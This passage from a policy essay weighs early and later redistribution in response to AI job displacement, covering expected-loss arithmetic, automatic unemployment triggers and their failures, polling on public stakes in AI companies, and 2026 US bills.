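People disagree most about whether later action would succeed. Halving the chance that it fails reduces the expected loss from waiting as much as halving either the chance of a collapse or the loss it would cause. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to insist on redistribution once AI displaces them. Someone who agrees might put the chance of success at 95 percent, and should then wait even if a collapse is certain, because the expected loss from waiting would be only 5. Someone who thinks, like Drago and Laine, that institutions weaken once people are unnecessary might put the chance of success at 10 percent, and should then act now if the chance of a collapse is above about 11 percent. The dispute over whether votes or strikes won the welfare state is largely a dispute about how likely later action is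 to succeed.

It is also the number people can do most to change, for example by organising a union or drafting a bill before they need it.

The example favors early action because it assumes that early action always works. Suppose instead that an early rule may fail and that people get only one attempt. With a 30 percent chance of collapse, acting early is then worthwhile only if the early rule is at least 33 percentage points more likely to succeed than later action. In the earlier illustration of repeal risks, a constitutional amendment had an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a statute had a 36 percent chance. If later action would work half the time, the amendment's advantage is 32 points, just under the threshold, so waiting is very slightly better. The statute is 14 points less likely to succeed than later action, so it would be worse than waiting even if it cost nothing.

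### Room to correct mistakes

Goldstein and Salib give a reason to think acting too early could do a lot of harm. They argue that democracies do well partly because they can correct errors. Voters can remove a government when they notice things are going badly, even if they couldn't have recognised the best policy in advance, and the losers accept this because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib expect the ability to correct errors to become more valuable as the range of possible futures widens. They point out that nobody in the days of the nineteenth-century coal miner could have imagined the twentieth-century ultrasound technician.

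They are defending democracy in general, but their argument is also a reason to avoid any rule that later voters can't easily change. Suppose a constitution guaranteed citizens the proceeds of a tax on AI tokens, and the tax raised almost nothing, as Growiec and colleagues expect. Citizens would need another amendment to tax chips instead, and chip owners would oppose it.

However, voters can correct errors only while they can still remove a government, and they might lose that ability if their country waits too long. Goldstein and Salib themselves warn that bad policies could last much longer without regular changes of power. Their argument is therefore a strong reason not to entrench a particular tax or benefit, but a weak reason not to entrench elections or give citizens assets they can use as they choose.

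The case for waiting is weak when a legislature could easily reverse the measure. Ramamurti thinks that underreacting to AI would be far worse than overreacting, and the think tank Equitable Growth, in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. These arguments are convincing for better unemployment insurance, which would also help people in an ordinary recession, but much less so for taking half the stock of an industry.

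### Why AI companies can't settle the matter themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public funds and taxes, and OpenAI has also suggested a 32-hour working week. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* gives three reasons why these offers won't produce a lasting settlement.

People have had to fight for social contracts. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers occupied factories and popular movements demanded something more radical. The essay's other example is Britain after 1945.

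The offers also lack legitimacy, because the companies causing the disruption are proposing terms that would preserve their own position. Most of the people who will lose their jobs don't know it yet, so nobody can accept on their behalf, and they will be free to reject the terms later. Public opinion fits this part of the argument. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43 percent of Americans thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and 9 percent thought they do so mainly to protect the public.

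Finally, the essay predicts that demands will grow as people who have lost work call for bans on AI in some industries, a veto for workers over automation and far heavier taxes than the companies have suggested.

These are good reasons to think the public won't feel bound by a company's offer, but they don't show that a company couldn't bind itself. If it gave shares irrevocably to a trust for citizens, the citizens would still own them even if they later asked for more. A pledge the company can rewrite would not bind it in the same way, as OpenAI's cap on investors' returns showed.

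The essay found plenty of anxiety about AI in May but no real backlash, defined as concrete demands for punitive policies. When Fox News asked Americans to name the most important issue facing the country, at most 1 percent said AI. The essay predicts a backlash once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and most people blame AI.

It calls this threshold "obviously arbitrary", but there is some reasoning behind it. Recent estimates suggest that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and Donald Trump would have lost the 2024 election if his share had been two points lower. Voters also react when friends, neighbours or grown-up children lose their jobs. But the estimates come mostly from recessions, when output and employment fall together, and nobody knows how voters would react to losing their jobs during a boom.

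If the prediction is right, waiting is safer than it looks. After a two-point rise in unemployment, more than nine in ten people in the labour force would still have jobs, so workers would still have most of their leverage when they became angry enough to use it. But if wages collapsed while everyone stayed employed, as in Korinek and Suh's model, there would be no rise in unemployment to serve as a warning.

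An angry public might not ask for redistribution. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*, a study supported by Google DeepMind. One in five workers said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their pay. Jacobs also notes that earlier automation seems to have pushed voters towards right-wing populist parties, which often don't support larger transfers, and that welfare benefits did not prevent this shift.

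The essay's alternative is to prepare. AI companies and governments would publish data on how employers use AI and which jobs disappear, and researchers would draft and test policies in advance, because politicians in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are already available. This would cost little and make later action more likely to succeed, though good data would help only people who could still make companies negotiate.

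### Laws that switch themselves on

The essay also recommends triggers, which would require AI companies to share profits and compensate people for lost jobs only if measured unemployment reached a certain level. A company that doubts forecasts of high unemployment could agree to this because it would expect to pay little, and voters wouldn't have to guess which forecast was right.

But a trigger doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a legislature can repeal a trigger just as it can repeal a tax. From 1997, a formula in American law was supposed to cut doctors' Medicare fees automatically if spending rose above a target. Congress allowed one cut, in 2002, then voted 17 times to block others before repealing the formula in 2015. The doctors were well organised and knew what they stood to lose. AI companies would be in the same position, while a trigger that hadn't yet paid anyone would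 have no recipients to defend it.

A trigger for a permanent payment therefore needs as much protection as the payment itself. Companies could, for example, put shares into an independent trust now. The trust could pay every citizen a small dividend from the start, giving them a reason to defend it, and pass full ownership to them if the trigger conditions were met.

In the worked example, suppose that setting up a trigger costs 2, compared with 10 for acting now. If the trigger worked 80 percent of the time, the expected cost would be 8, made up of 2 for setup and 6 for the chance of failure. That is lower than the cost of acting now or of waiting with even odds. If the trigger worked only half the time, the expected cost would be 17, the highest of the three. It has to work more than about 73 percent of the time to beat acting now.

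A trigger can fail without anyone cheating if it measures the wrong thing. American law gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment is high, but usually only if the rate is also well above its level in earlier years. By 2012, people in many states had lost those weeks while jobs were still scarce, because unemployment was no longer rising. If automation kept unemployment permanently high, a trigger written this way would eventually stop applying.

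Governments can also change the statistics that a trigger depends on. In 2005 Argentina issued securities that paid investors when its economy grew fast enough. It later changed how it calculated growth, reported a figure for 2013 just below the threshold and paid nothing. A London court ruled in 2023 that Argentina owed about €1.3 billion. Unemployed citizens suing their own government would not have a contract that a foreign court would enforce, as those investors did.

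President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, within hours of a weak jobs report in August 2025. There is no evidence that anyone has altered the unemployment figures since, but the dismissal shows that the agency is exposed to pressure. A government could also lower the official unemployment rate without falsifying it, by moving people into training or early retirement, where statisticians don't count them as unemployed.

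Proving that AI caused the job losses would be harder still, because the companies that might have to pay would hold much of the evidence. The Economic Policy Institute, in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, avoids the problem by proposing help for workers who lose a job "for any reason". That standard suits unemployment insurance, but it would be too broad for a permanent transfer of shares, because American unemployment has passed 8.5 percent in four downturns since 1970 that AI did not cause.

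A trigger would be harder to manipulate if it used several measures, such as employment among people aged 25 to 54, typical pay and the labour share, and fired when any one of them crossed its threshold. It would also cause more false alarms. A legislature could accept false alarms for temporary payments, but require the change to last two or three years before any permanent transfer began.

### Who could pass a measure today?

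The 69 percent support for Senator Sanders's stock transfer plan in Verasight's June survey is weaker than it looks. Only 21 percent strongly supported the plan, and the question had no "not sure" option. When the same survey asked whom people trusted to judge whether an AI model was safe, 56 percent chose the option saying they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed the plan, and the other half read Sanders's name. Support was 69 percent in the first group and 64 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But among Republicans, support was 59 percent without Sanders's name and 48 percent with it. In another poll that month, reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could tick as many AI policies as they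 wanted from a list. A tax on AI that paid a dividend was the most popular, but only 39.9 percent ticked it. Politicians could probably support a public stake without losing many votes, but few voters seem likely to punish them for ignoring it.

Politicians elsewhere rarely discuss redistribution in connection with AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, made between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to pick out 5,317 that linked AI to work and to label the responses that speakers proposed, and checked samples against human coders. These were the proportions:

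| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Promoting and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including basic income and shorter hours | 2.3% |

Taxes meant to discourage automation count as regulation here, so the last figure slightly understates interest in redistribution. The little discussion of compensation came almost entirely from the left. Radical-right parties, whose voters include many people at risk from automation, mostly joined the mainstream right in promoting AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that there may not yet be enough people who have lost out to AI to form a constituency. The speeches also end two months before Sanders introduced his bill.

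Some unions and think tanks want to rebuild workers' power first and bargain over AI's gains afterwards. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and giving workers seats on company boards. A levy would also give every worker money to spend on training, legal help or union membership. Ramamurti suggests that American workers bargain over AI across whole industries, as California's fast-food workers now bargain over pay through a state council. These plans would improve workers' odds of winning a share of AI's gains later, but wouldn't secure one directly. They would help only if they passed soon enough for workers to use their new rights while employers still needed their labour.

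In the United States, members of Congress have moved faster than the Free Systems essay expected. In May it found no bill that combined populist measures with the scale of job loss that AI companies predict. Several followed within six months, although, as Blake notes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), widespread unemployment caused by AI had still not arrived. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the recent bills focus on training. These four go further:

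| Sponsor | Introduced in 2026 | Main measure | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders | June | A public fund takes half the stock of large AI companies | None |
| Representative Casar | August | A tax on AI companies pays for public jobs | The tax rate rises with unemployment |
| Senator Kelly | September | A charge on technology companies pays for training and a stronger safety net | None |
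| Senator Wyden | October | Unemployment benefits last up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual 26 | Unemployment of 8.5% |

The tax in Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) would pay for work such as building houses and caring for children and old people, which might appeal to the workers in Jacobs's survey who wouldn't give up a job for cash. If its trigger also lowered the tax rate when unemployment fell, the programme would lose funding as it put people into work. Wyden's trigger is simpler, but a year of benefits would help people between jobs more than people whose occupation had disappeared.

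Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) has the broadest declared support of the four, with backers including the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and McEntarfer. It also requires much less of AI companies than Sanders's proposal does.

In September, Sanders and Casar proposed gaining time instead, by permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until new safety rules are in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

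All the sponsors of these bills are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them. If they have to reintroduce the bills next year, each bill will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law before January 2029.

Fortune (2026) reports industry estimates that companies would donate between 1 and 5 percent of their shares under the voluntary plan linked to Trump and OpenAI. If every company covered by the Sanders bill did so, the fund would hold between $140 billion and $700 billion at the valuations Sanders uses. If it paid out 4 percent a year, it could give each American between $16 and $82 annually. That wouldn't replace anyone's wages, but in a crisis Congress could enlarge an existing fund much faster than it could create one.
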